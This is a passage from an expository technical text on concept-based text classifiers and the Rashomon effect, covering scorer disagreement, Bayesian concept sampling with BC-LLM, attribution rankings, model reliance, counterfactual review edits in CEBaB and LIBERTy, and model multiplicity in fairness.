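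Mukherjee and colleagues tested the system on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with human labels for food, service, ambiance and noise. For "The service was fantastic and the food was very good", the scorers' probabilities had an average variance of 0.001 (a standard deviation of about 0.03). For "Lobster Mac & Cheese is incredible. Service was terrible", the average variance was 0.017 (a standard deviation of about 0.13). The system wrongly labelled the second review negative, although a person could easily tell that it praises the food and criticizes the service.

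Predictions were less accurate when the scorers disagreed more. Mukherjee and colleagues divided the reviews at the median of both scorer disagreement and predicted ambiguity. Accuracy fell from 78.8% with low disagreement to 56.6% with high disagreement among the clearer reviews, and from 85.7% to 65.3% among the more ambiguous ones. For individual reviews, the correlation between disagreement and error was modest, at 0.29 in the RoBERTa-based version. Giving all five scorers the same adapter rank lowered it to 0.21, so the observed disagreement depends partly on how different the scorers are by design.

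Some disagreements between scorers have no correct resolution because the review doesn't reveal the reviewer's opinion. CEBaB's annotators could answer "unknown" in such cases, and did so for 25% of food labels, 45% of service labels, 63% of ambiance labels and 76% of noise labels. Two scorers can match every clear human label on noise and still differ on most reviews, depending on what they do when the text says little about it. CREDENCE therefore predicts human uncertainty separately, and its predictions correlated with how often annotators answered "unknown" (correlation up to 0.785).

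Language models that label concepts introduce similar uncertainty. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, criticise earlier systems for ignoring this uncertainty in training. Their method estimates how reliable each label is, with a statistical guarantee that does not assume a particular distribution, and uses that estimate when training the classifier. This may reduce the influence of doubtful labels, but a language model can also apply an unusual reading of "good service" consistently and with high confidence.

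CREDENCE uses one final layer for all five scorers, so the experiment cannot show how much the weights would change between scorers. An analyst could measure this by fitting a separate final layer to each scorer's output and comparing the layers' weights and their accuracy on held-out reviews. The same comparison works for two language models that label the same texts.

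## Estimating and reporting the whole set of good classifiers

When the concept vocabulary can vary too, comparing final layers one scorer at a time is not enough, because nobody can list every concept that a language model might propose. Feng and colleagues' system, BC-LLM, instead samples classifiers with different concepts by moving from one short concept list to another, visiting lists that predict the label well more often.

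### Sampling concept lists

BC-LLM adapts a standard method from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis gives every possible concept list a *prior* probability before anyone looks at the labels, then updates that probability according to how well the list predicts them. The updated probabilities form the *posterior*.

Every list has the same number of concepts, K. To get started, a language model extracts short keyphrases such as "diabetes" from each text, and a logistic regression finds the keyphrases that best predict the label. The language model turns these into K concepts, each phrased as a question. The system then updates one concept at a time:

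1. It drops the concept and picks a random half of the training texts.
2. On that half, it fits a logistic regression with the remaining concepts and the keyphrases, to find out which keyphrases add the most.
3. It shows the remaining concepts and the top keyphrases to the language model, which proposes ten replacements and gives each a probability.
4. The language model scores every text on all ten candidates, with one call per text.
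5. The system picks one candidate, favouring those that predict the labels in the other half well, and decides at random whether to accept it.

With a single candidate, the probability of accepting it is

α = min{1, p(y_other | y_half, new list) / p(y_other | y_half, old list)}

Each p is the probability that a classifier with that list gives to the labels in the other half, averaged over the weights plausible given the first half. The system always accepts a new list that predicts better. If the other half has 500 texts and the new list's log-loss is 0.002 higher per text, the ratio is e⁻¹, so the system accepts the new list 37% of the time.

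The split avoids the problems of two simpler designs. If the language model proposed concepts without seeing any data, most would be irrelevant and the system would reject nearly all of them. If the model saw all the data and the system treated the model's proposals as draws from the posterior, the acceptance probability would always be 1, and nothing would filter out bad concepts.

Feng and colleagues go through the K positions about five times. With four concepts and 1,000 texts, this takes 20 updates and about 20,000 calls to score the candidates.

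### What the convergence theorem leaves open

Feng and colleagues prove that as the number of training texts grows, the sampler's long-run distribution puts a probability approaching 1 on the concept list with the lowest achievable log-loss. The theorem assumes that the language model always has at least some fixed chance of proposing the right concepts, that exactly one list is best, ignoring the order of its concepts, and that every other list is worse by at least some fixed amount. It doesn't require the language model's proposals to follow a consistent prior, or the true relationship between concepts and label to be logistic.

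This last assumption rules out ties. In general, the posterior divides its probability evenly between two equally predictive lists only if they give the same probability for every text. Otherwise, chance differences add up. Suppose two lists have the same average log-loss over the whole population, but their losses on a single text differ with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 1,000 texts, the typical difference in total log-likelihood is about 3.2, which makes one list around 24 times as probable as the other. With 100,000 texts, the typical difference is 32, and practically all of the probability goes to one list, though another sample of texts could just as easily favour the other.

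The theorem also describes the sampler after unlimited updates, but the experiments use only a few dozen. The "best" list is the one whose scores best predict the label, and its concepts do not necessarily cause the outcome.

### Two tests on clinical notes

Feng and colleagues simulated labels for real hospital notes to check whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts. The labels depended on five yes/no concepts: whether the patient drank alcohol, smoked, used recreational drugs, was unemployed or was retired. They told the language model that the texts were patient notes but not what the label meant. BC-LLM had to find six concepts from 100 to 800 notes.

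With 400 notes, it predicted as well as a classifier that used the five true concepts. With 800, the samples had largely converged on the right subjects but still contained many versions of the smoking question. Feng and colleagues consider this the desired result because the versions are essentially impossible to distinguish.

In the BC-LLM test, a learned concept counted as correct if its scores had an absolute correlation above 0.5 with those of a true concept, so the test measures whether BC-LLM finds the right subject, not the right wording. The example prompt also instructs the language model not to propose a concept that would agree with an existing one on more than 95% of texts. Near-synonyms therefore tend to appear in different samples. As with stability selection, it is better to count the samples that contain at least one version of a concept.

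The second test used real outcomes. A hospital already had a model that used lab values and other tabular data to predict whether heart failure patients would be readmitted. BC-LLM added four concepts from the discharge notes, using 1,000 patients for training and 500 for testing. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen readmitted patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who was not readmitted.

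| Method | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 0.64 | 0.58–0.70 |
| Concepts proposed once, without iteration | 0.59 | 0.52–0.65 |
| Concepts added one at a time from errors | 0.59 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Word counts | 0.52 | 0.46–0.58 |

The hospital's original model had an AUC of 0.60. The intervals for the three concept-based methods overlap a great deal, so BC-LLM's advantage is uncertain. A paired comparison on the same 500 patients would be more precise. Four clinicians, who did not know which method produced which concept, gave BC-LLM's concepts an average relevance of 2.5 out of 3, compared with at most 2.1 for the other methods.

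The most frequent concept was "history of drug use", which appeared in 76% of the samples. "Complex medical history" appeared in 59%, hypertension in 47% and uncontrolled diabetes in 41%. "Substance dependence", which is close in meaning to "history of drug use", appeared in only 6%.

These frequencies are rough. Feng and colleagues describe keeping the last 20 lists, but the published figures all match multiples of 1/17, so 0.76 probably means 13 lists out of 17. Consecutive lists differ by at most one concept, and a newly accepted concept stays until its position comes up again four updates later. Thirteen appearances could therefore reflect as few as four decisions to accept or keep the concept. Feng and colleagues suggest about ten passes through the list to measure uncertainty about concepts, but their experiments used five.

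### A posterior is not a Rashomon set

BC-LLM's samples can miss good classifiers because they come from a posterior, which depends on the amount of data in a way that a Rashomon set does not. Suppose one list has a log-loss 0.01 higher per text than another. With 1,000 texts, its total log-likelihood is lower by 10, so the likelihood ratio is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If the two lists have equal prior probability, the sampler will almost never visit the worse one, even though both belong to the Rashomon set at a tolerance of 0.01.

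The difference is large even when many lists are nearly as good as the best. In the earlier example with ten concepts that each have a near-synonym, replacing a concept with its synonym raised the log-loss by 0.0025, and 386 lists had a log-loss within 0.01 of the best. The table shows the posterior if all 1,024 possible lists have the same prior probability. It ignores chance variation between training sets.

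| Training texts | Posterior probability of the best list | Lists in the Rashomon set |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 386 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 386 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 386 |

With 100 texts, the posterior is also too broad, because almost half of its probability falls on lists outside the Rashomon set. With 10,000 texts, someone who looked only at the posterior samples would conclude that the choice of concepts was settled, although 385 other lists are almost as good.

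The posterior is the right tool for finding the list that predicts best. To find the lists that predict well enough, an analyst could keep BC-LLM's proposals but change the rule for accepting them. Each update scores ten candidates, so 20 updates produce about 200 candidate lists, most of which the sampler discards. The analyst could save them all, refit their final layers, and keep every list whose loss on a separate validation set is within the tolerance. This would still miss any good list that the language model never proposed.

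### Why no single ranking fits every good classifier

A reader faced with dozens of good classifiers will probably still ask which concepts matter most. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of features cannot have all of these properties if two good models disagree about the order of a pair:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts it higher.
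- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every good model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other.

The proof uses two restaurant classifiers: A gives ambiance more weight than noise, and B does the opposite. A complete ranking must put one of these concepts above the other, and a stable ranking must be the same for both classifiers. If the ranking puts ambiance higher, it is not faithful to B. If it puts noise higher, it is not faithful to A.

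The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, but the core result is simple enough to check by hand. Some of the paper's broader claims are less secure. The ranking of two correlated features is a coin flip, as the paper describes it, only if the training procedure treats them symmetrically. In the paper's data on breast tumours, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons between models, but two others with a correlation of 0.82 did so in only 2%, because one was clearly more important. A lightly penalised lasso will keep two useful concepts with a correlation of 0.3, which contradicts the paper's claim that lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, however weak the correlation.

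In one test on text, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups, using up to 1,000 words as features. The most important word was unstable for 60% of the posts, and the top three words were unstable for 91%. Yet the models' rankings of words had an average correlation of 0.905, and only two pairs of words changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. The least stable pair, "eternal" and "hell", did so in 18.6%. The overall ranking can therefore be fairly stable even when explanations of individual posts are not. Most pairs of words are only weakly correlated, so a vocabulary of overlapping concepts would probably have a larger share of unstable pairs.

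Which property to give up depends on the question. Someone who wants to know why a particular classifier rejected their application needs an explanation that is faithful to that classifier, even if the explanation for another classifier would be different. Statements that hold across the good classifiers are more useful for learning what drives restaurant ratings.

### Ranges of weights and of reliance

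Suppose a linear regression predicts a restaurant's rating from food and service scores, which have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The best weights are 0.5 each, which give a mean squared error of 1. An analyst refits the model on five small samples and measures each version's error on the whole population.

| Refit | Food | Service | Sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.016 |
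| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.009 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.016 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.001 |
| Average weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.000 |

With a tolerance of 0.016, all five refits are in the Rashomon set. Food has the larger weight in three of them, so a majority vote would rank it first, although the two average weights are equal.

Five refits cover only part of the set. For a linear final layer, the ellipsoid from the analysis of correlated concepts gives the full range without any refitting. If a is a vector of coefficients, the combination aᵀθ can move from its best value by up to

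√(2ε aᵀH⁻¹a)

in either direction. For squared error, H is twice the correlation matrix. With a = (1, 0), the formula gives a range of about 0.09 to 0.91 for the weight of food. With a = (1, 1), it gives 0.87 to 1.13 for the sum, so the refits' identical sums slightly understate how much the sum can vary. With a = (1, −1), the difference between the weights runs from −0.8 to 0.8.

A range of weights does not directly show how much the predictions depend on a concept. Fisher and colleagues define a model's *reliance* on a variable as its expected loss with that variable scrambled, divided by its ordinary loss. Here, scrambling means giving each review the food score of another review chosen at random. A reliance of 1 means scrambling does not change the loss, and a reliance of 2 means it doubles the loss. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon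 set.

In the restaurant example, reliance on food runs from 1.02 to 2.56, and by symmetry so does reliance on service. Some good models hardly use the food score, while the error of others more than doubles without it. Every good model in the class would need the food score if the lower end were well above 1, and none would rely on it much if the upper end were close to 1.

The upper end can be informative even about a model that nobody can inspect. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They calculated how much models that predicted its scores well could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the good models relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does.

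Fisher and colleagues give a procedure for computing the interval for linear models, which would also work for a linear final layer with fixed concept scores and squared error. Computing the interval for neural networks remains an open problem, so if a trained scorer is allowed to vary, the interval has to be estimated from a sample of models and may be too narrow.

### Partial rankings

*Partial Order in Chaos* recommends a partial ranking, which keeps only the statements on which all good models agree and so may leave some concepts unordered. In the restaurant example, food and service would be unordered. If the regression also included price, and price had a larger weight than food and service in every good model, the partial ranking would put price first and still leave food and service unordered.

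The paper's example shows how a complete ranking can hide disagreement between models. Five small neural networks learned a function in which two correlated inputs, x₁ and x₂, play symmetrical roles. At a point where both inputs had the same value, four of the networks gave x₂ more importance. The average attribution was 4.65 for x₂ and 3.90 for x₁, which suggests a difference that does not exist in the true function. The remaining network had the second-lowest test error of the five. All five networks gave x₁ and x₂ more importance than the other two inputs, so the partial ranking placed both above those inputs but did not rank x₂ above x₁.

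The paper also proves that whenever its partial ranking places one item above another, the rankings from averaging models and from averaging ranks do too. The partial ranking is more cautious because it can leave some pairs unordered.

For a linear final layer, checking a pair takes one calculation. If both concepts have positive weights on a common scale, one ranks above the other only if the range of the difference between their weights excludes zero. With the log-loss tolerance of 0.01 from the earlier table, two concepts with a correlation of 0.95 can be ordered only if their best weights differ by more than 2.00. A vocabulary with many near-synonyms may therefore have hardly any ordered pairs. A larger tolerance can only remove orderings, so it helps to publish the partial ranking at several tolerances.

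### Group weights

Another option is to report correlated concepts together. In all five refits, food and service have a combined weight of 1.0. Fisher and colleagues' definition also allows scrambling several variables at once. Scrambling food and service together gives a reliance between 2.67 and 3.17, so every good model in the example depends heavily on at least one of them.

Caraker and colleagues similarly suggest that reports on correlated features state each group's total importance, give the rate at which its members change order, and explain that their individual importance is interchangeable. When classifiers have different vocabularies, the analyst first has to match their concepts.

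Adding weights makes sense only if the concepts' scores share a scale and point in the same direction. For "praises the food" and "complains about the food", the analyst would reverse the second concept's scores before adding the weights. The analyst should also choose the groups before looking at the weights, because it is easy to find some combination of concepts that happens to be stable.

A group's contribution can vary between refits even when the group's weight is stable. A review that scores +1 on both food and service gets a group contribution of 1.0 in every refit, but for a review that scores +1 on food and −1 on service, the contributions in the five refits are +0.8, −0.6, +0.4, −0.8 and +0.2. The refits differ on whether the meal as a whole raised or lowered the second review's predicted rating, and an explanation should report this.

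### Giving the shared part to one concept

When concepts are correlated, some methods credit the information they share to only one of them. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the variation inside a neural network each concept explains. The method first finds combinations of the concepts and the label that track the network's activations. Within each combination, it starts with the variable that has the largest weight and then counts only what each further variable adds, so the first variable gets credit for everything it shares with the others. Rane and colleagues present this as a convention, because the data cannot determine how to divide the shared part. They chose it to avoid false alarms about concepts merely correlated with something the network uses.

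Rane and colleagues tested their method on images and brain scans, not text. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The method attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports that attribution.

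The convention is less suitable for near-synonyms. The average model in the restaurant example weights food and service equally, at 0.5 each, but whichever concept comes first explains 97.5% of the variance in the predictions, and the other adds 2.5%. A tiny difference that changes the order would reverse the two figures.

Rane and colleagues also report the share of variation that none of the listed concepts explains, which was about 22% of the output's variance in a network that predicts age from brain scans. Researchers could calculate a similar figure for a text classifier's trained concept layer, using human concept labels, to check whether the scores contain something other than the named concepts. The figure would not identify what that is, and part of the unexplained variation could come from concepts that the network represents nonlinearly.

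### Averaging the good classifiers

When a pair is unstable, Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models with different random seeds and averaging each feature's mean absolute SHAP value. If the models are trained independently, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of models. However, the averages don't faithfully describe each individual model.

The order of near-synonyms can take many models to stabilize. For the two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98, the order still changed in 29.8% of comparisons when each average covered 25 models. The paper reports no changes with 50 models, but only 50 were trained, so there was probably just one average. By the paper's formula, reducing the rate to 5% would take about 120 models. The order of two such similar features hardly matters for a practical decision, so reporting a tie avoids the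 computation needed to train 120 models.

A natural objection is that an average explanation describes no real model. For a final layer on one fixed set of concept scores, this is easy to answer when the loss is convex, as log-loss and squared error are. If θ₁, …, θ_M are the weights of M classifiers in the Rashomon set, convexity gives

L((θ₁ + … + θ_M)/M) ≤ (L(θ₁) + … + L(θ_M))/M ≤ L(θ_ref) + ε

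The classifier with the averaged weights is therefore also in the set. Its contributions on any text are exactly the averages of the M classifiers' contributions, so someone could deploy it and explain its decisions without approximation. In the restaurant example, its error is 1.000, lower than that of any of the five refits.

If one classifier gives food a weight of +0.4 and another gives it −0.4, averaging the signed weights produces a classifier with a weight of 0 for food, but the average absolute importance is still 0.4. Caraker and colleagues average absolute values, so their averages need not match any model.

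The argument also fails if accuracy defines the Rashomon set, because accuracy is not convex. The averaged classifier may still be accurate, but one would have to test it. Averaging can also make the classifier less sparse. Two final layers that use ten concepts each can average to one that uses 20, which may be too many for a readable explanation. Averaging BC-LLM's samples, which each have only a few concepts, has the same effect.

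If the classifiers use different scorers, one can average their logits instead. The averaged classifier's log-loss is no higher than the average log-loss of the individual classifiers, but classifying a text requires running every scorer, which gives each concept several scores. An explanation could give the average contribution of "good service" and its range across scorers.

### Explaining one decision

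If an organisation uses classifier A, its explanation of a decision should begin with A's own contributions, because those produced the label. The Rashomon set shows which parts of that explanation would stay the same under another equally good classifier. For the review of the superb lamb in the bleak, loud room, ambiance makes the largest contribution under A, at −2.0. If B and the classifiers between A and B are as good as A, the contribution of ambiance can be anywhere from −2.0 to −0.4. Noise has the same range, but the two contributions always add up to −2.4.

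An explanation with these figures would show the owner that the room rather than the food led to the prediction, and that the classifier gives no good reason to prefer redecorating over acoustic panels. The figures hold only for a particular vocabulary, scorer, loss, tolerance and validation set, so a report should state these too.

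## What evidence can choose among equally accurate classifiers

Under the definition that Ganesh and colleagues adopt, the Rashomon effect lasts only while no evidence supports one account over the others. New evidence can therefore shrink a set of good classifiers. The relevant evidence depends on what someone wants to know.

### What a classifier uses and what drives the label

A classifier's weights and concept scores explain why it predicted that a reviewer would not recommend the restaurant. For the review of the superb lamb, ambiance contributed most in classifier A and noise contributed most in B, and both explanations are faithful to their own classifiers. However, the weights in A and B imply opposite answers about whether diners themselves mind a bleak room more than a loud one. The classifiers' equal accuracy cannot settle this question about diners, because few test reviews complain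 about only one of the two.

The weights explain only how the concept scores lead to a decision, so a full explanation of the classifier also requires testing the scorer.

### Correcting one concept by hand

A user of a concept bottleneck model can override a concept score that looks wrong and let the final layer recompute the label. Changing the score of concept k from φₖ to φ̃ₖ moves the logit by

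θₖ(φ̃ₖ − φₖ)

The effect of a correction therefore depends on the weight of the corrected concept, which accuracy may not determine. Suppose the scorer gives another review the same scores as the lamb review, including −1 each for ambiance and noise. A user then finds that the noise complaint was about roadworks outside and changes the noise score to 0. The table gives the probability of a recommendation after this and other corrections.

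| Correction | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 23% |
| Noise changed to 0 | 31% | 69% |
| Ambiance changed to 0 | 69% | 31% |
| Both changed to 0 | 77% | 77% |

Correcting the noise score changes the label in B but not in A. Correcting both scores has the same effect in both classifiers, because the two weights add up to the same total in each. The Rashomon slice gave a more extreme case on images, where reversing the same five tiger concepts didn't reduce accuracy at all for some members but eliminated nearly all of it for others.

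Tan and colleagues describe a restaurant review for which their classifier misjudged two concepts, "waiting time" and "waiting area". ChatGPT's corrections were enough to fix the predicted label, although ChatGPT got one of the concepts wrong and a person had to correct it. Given the same corrections, another classifier with the same accuracy might have kept its original label.

Human corrections do not always help. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, helped by a classifier that used six concepts, such as time pressure and a request for a reply. Participants who could edit the concept scores changed 22% of the wrong scores but also 9% of the correct ones. They judged 82% of emails correctly when they had changed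 a score and 83% when they had not.

The other study used photographs of two sparrow species, with concepts that are easier to check, such as a striped chest. Participants changed 33% of the wrong scores and only 5% of the correct ones. They were 88% accurate when they changed a score and 79% accurate when they didn't, but they chose when to intervene, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference. In both studies, about a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did.

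Each study used a single classifier, so neither shows how corrections would work across a Rashomon set. But if users sometimes change correct scores on vague concepts, their mistakes will have a larger effect on a classifier that gives those concepts large weights. Before choosing a classifier, a developer could apply the same typical corrections to every good candidate and count how many change their label.

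### Texts edited to change one concept

When two concepts nearly always occur together, one way to separate their effects is to write texts in which only one of them changes. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) did this for restaurant reviews in *CEBaB*. They took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to change what each said about food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. A worker might turn praise for the food into a complaint, or remove any opinion of it. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. For every text, five workers labelled each of the four concepts and five gave a rating from one to five stars.

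The change in a classifier's output after one of these edits shows what the classifier responds to, and the change in the human ratings shows what readers respond to. The table gives the average effect of turning a complaint into praise, with a fine-tuned BERT model as the classifier.

| Concept | Change in human rating (stars) | Change in BERT's predicted rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
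| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, and the concepts rank in the same order in both. But service affects BERT about 45% more strongly than it affects readers, so a faithful explanation of BERT would overstate how much service matters to readers. The gap is approximate because the averages may not cover exactly the same reviews.

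For a concept-based classifier with a linear final layer, editing concept k changes the logit by

θₖΔφₖ + Σ_(j ≠ k) θⱼΔφⱼ

where Δφ is the change in a concept's score. If the edit and the scorer both work as intended, the second term is zero. Turning a noise complaint into praise then raises the logit by 0.8 in A and by 4.0 in B. If the edit also raises the score for service, either the editor changed more than the noise or the scorer is mixing up the two concepts.

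The human ratings then show which classifier is closer to readers' judgments. A and B are invented, but neither would match CEBaB's figures, in which food has about twice the effect of ambiance and more than twice that of noise. A gives ambiance twice the weight of food, and B gives noise twice the weight of food. Dividing the combined weight of ambiance and noise, 2.4, in proportion to their human effects would give ambiance 1.35 and noise 1.05. A classifier with those weights would agree with A and B on every review where ambiance and noise have the same score.

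Explanation tools are a poor substitute for the edits. Abraham and colleagues compared the effects that several tools estimated for BERT with the actual effects of the edits. A simple baseline did best overall. For each edit, it found another original review with the concept labels that the edited review should have, and compared BERT's predictions for that review and the unedited one. S-Learner was one of the few methods that matched the baseline on any measure. It fits a logistic regression from concept labels to the model's predictions, much like the final layer of a concept-based classifier.

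Edited reviews can also show how an incomplete concept vocabulary affects an explanation method's errors. *MCCE* (2024) tests this by leaving out each of the four concepts in turn when building the method.

### What edits can get wrong

In 99% of the edits, most annotators agreed that the target concept now had the intended value, but other things may also have changed. For example, one pair of edited versions in CEBaB is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The first was supposed to complain about the ambiance and the second to express no opinion of it. Most annotators accepted both, but the rating rose from one star to five because the reviewer's overall opinion had changed. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) accordingly calls CEBaB's edits approximate counterfactuals.

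Different people also make the same edit differently. In CEBaB, 176 pairs of edits started from the same review and had the same goal. In most of these pairs, the majority ratings differed by at most one star, but one star is more than the average effect of the noise concept. Comparing concepts therefore requires many edits. If the effects of individual edits have a standard deviation of one star, an observed gap of 0.21 stars, like the one between ambiance and noise, becomes statistically significant with about 175 independent pairs of reviews per concept. CEBaB has 947 pairs for ambiance and 1,145 for noise, though some share an original review.

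The effects also depend on which reviews people edit. Removing a complaint about the food raised the rating by 1.37 stars on average, and removing praise lowered it by 1.02. If these effects were the same for every review, turning a complaint into praise would add 2.39 stars, but the average was 1.84.

CEBaB's ratings come from people who read the reviews, not from the diners. Its edited reviews can show that readers infer a worse experience from a noise complaint, but testing whether a noisy room made the diner less patient with the waiter would require an experiment in restaurants.

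### Texts generated from known rules

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) criticise CEBaB for its short texts, small number of concepts and reliance on human edits. They instead specify a causal model of how concepts affect one another and the label, including random variation. A language model then writes a text from the concept values, using a template based on real text and a description of the author. To create an edited version, they change one concept, recompute everything that depends on it, and have the language model write the text again with all the random choices held fixed. They used this method to build datasets for detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence.

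LIBERTy measures a different effect from CEBaB's. If education affects work experience in the causal model, changing a candidate's education may also change the experience listed on the CV. The measured effect includes both changes, while a weight in a linear final layer describes the effect of one concept with the others held fixed. A classifier with the right weights could therefore appear wrong if someone compared them directly with LIBERTy's effects.

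Toker and colleagues also introduce *order-faithfulness*, which measures whether an explanation ranks the effects of two concept changes in the same order as their actual effects on the model's output. The measure compares each explanation with its own classifier, so explanations of A and B could both get a perfect score while ranking ambiance and noise in opposite orders. A high score therefore gives no reason to prefer A or B as an account of diners.

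Because the researchers wrote the rules, they could also check whether models responded to concepts as strongly as the rules specified. Fine-tuned models could track these effects, but some general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, barely reacted to demographic concepts such as a candidate's race. Toker and colleagues think this may result from safety training. An explanation that race had almost no effect could be faithful to such a model's prediction but wrong about how the labels were produced. The rules are known only for these synthetic texts, so matching them does not show that a classifier has found the causes of real hiring decisions.

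### Data in which the concepts come apart

An easier approach is to find existing texts in which the concepts are less correlated. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 ordinary restaurant reviews describe a charming but deafening room, compared with 300 of 1,000 reviews of live-music bars. In all the other reviews, ambiance and noise have equal scores, so A and B agree. If 70% of the reviewers in these charming but deafening rooms recommend the place, the results are as follows.

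| Test data | Reviews on which A and B disagree | A correct | B correct | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restaurants | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.8 points |
| Live-music bars | 300 | 210 | 90 | 12 points |

McNemar's test gives a statistic of 3.2 for the ordinary reviews, which is not significant at the 5% level, and 48 for the bars.

D'Amour's large study of underspecification also found differences between equally accurate models, though not in concept-based classifiers. Medical imaging models differed in their sensitivity to the type of camera, and clinical risk models differed in their sensitivity to doctors' behaviour. The digit-addition test, which left certain pairs of digits out of training, revealed similar differences between concept-based classifiers.

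A new source can differ in more than the correlation between concepts. People who go to live-music bars probably mind noise less than other diners, so A's advantage there might not carry over to a quiet bistro. Testing on several sources helps because they are less likely to all differ from ordinary restaurants in the same way. Edited texts avoid much of this problem because each comparison starts from the same review.

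Texts that separate the concepts can also go into the training data. Suppose the scores on two concepts have a correlation of 0.95. If a fifth of the training texts had independent scores instead, the overall correlation would fall to 0.76, and each weight could move by only ±0.49 instead of ±1.01 within a log-loss tolerance of 0.01. Abraham and colleagues provide one training set with the edited versions of reviews and another with only one text from each group of versions. They provide the second because a model trained on several versions could learn the concepts' effects by comparing them, which would make a test of explanation methods unfair. Someone who wants a classifier with better-determined weights can train on the edited versions, but then the test edits have to come from other reviews.

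### Letting an expert choose

Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer an expert several sets of concepts and let the expert pick the most sensible one. Their method has three steps:

1. It samples many concept-based classifiers, each with its own learned concepts.
2. It discards those below a chosen accuracy.
3. It selects a small, varied group from the rest. In the greedy version, it starts with a random classifier and repeatedly adds the one that differs most from its closest match in the group.

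The first test used artificial data, with six clusters of points arranged in a hexagon. Each concept was a line separating some clusters from others, and seven different combinations of concepts could classify the data accurately. With 20 proposals, the best versions of the greedy method found six of the seven combinations. Grouping similar classifiers and taking one from the middle of each group found only one combination, as did the greedy method when it measured difference using cosine similarity.

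The second test used vital signs from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. The label indicated whether at least two of five measurements had crossed a danger threshold, and each threshold was a true concept. When the method proposed individual concepts, it found four of the five and missed blood pressure. When it proposed whole sets, a correct set appeared within the first one to three proposals, depending on the version. A set counted as correct if each of its concepts matched a different true one, so it probably did not need all five.

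Neither test involved text or a human expert. Clinicians rated BC-LLM's concepts for relevance, but they were not choosing between equally accurate classifiers. Experts can contribute evidence if they know something that the training data do not show, such as that a measurement is unreliable on one ward. But Brown and colleagues want the expert to choose the explanation that best fits what the expert already expects, and this cannot reveal that the expectations are wrong.

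An expert can also set constraints, such as requiring that praise for the food never lower a predicted rating. In the earlier regression on food and tone, this constraint would raise the weight of food from −0.29 to zero and reduce the explained variance by only 2.3 percentage points. The constrained classifier might be easier to defend, although the negative weight was not an error.

### Fairness and simplicity

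A developer can also choose a classifier for reasons that provide no evidence about what drives the label. Classifiers in the Rashomon slice had different fairness gaps at similar accuracy, so a developer could pick the one with the smallest gap. A developer might also prefer a classifier with five concepts to one with 20, because people can check five more easily.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, see this freedom as a major advantage. They argue that ordinary machine learning gives people one model and forces them to start again when they find a flaw in it. With the whole Rashomon set available, a developer can instead search it for models that meet a new requirement. One of their tools finds every small decision tree within a set tolerance of the best one. Another lets people browse the results, such as 1,365 trees for predicting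 reoffending. The same search can test a claim that no fairer model of equal accuracy exists.

In a credit-scoring example, two models with similar accuracy differed in how much they relied on a measure of revolving debt. A logistic regression was 73.1% accurate and an interpretable two-layer model was 73.8% accurate, a difference well within the variation between test sets. Scrambling the values of the debt measure raised the logistic regression's loss by 23% but did not change the two-layer model's loss.

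Rudin and colleagues make these claims mainly for noisy tabular data. Once a scorer has rated every text on a fixed list of concepts, the ratings form a table, so their tools could search for final layers or small trees. The search would not cover other concept lists or scorers. It would also treat scores that leak label information as ordinary data, so it could select a model that looks simple only because one concept's scores encode much of the label.

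### Who benefits from the choice?

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, agree that having many good models can be useful. A lender could choose one that relies on things applicants can change, so that rejected applicants have a realistic way to qualify later. They also argue that US discrimination law pressures lenders to adopt the least discriminatory of several equally accurate models.

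They worry that the same freedom makes it hard to justify a decision. If an equally accurate model would have approved a loan, "we used the most accurate model" doesn't sufficiently answer the rejected applicant. The problem remains even if every model rejects the applicant, because another model might have offered an easier way to get approved.

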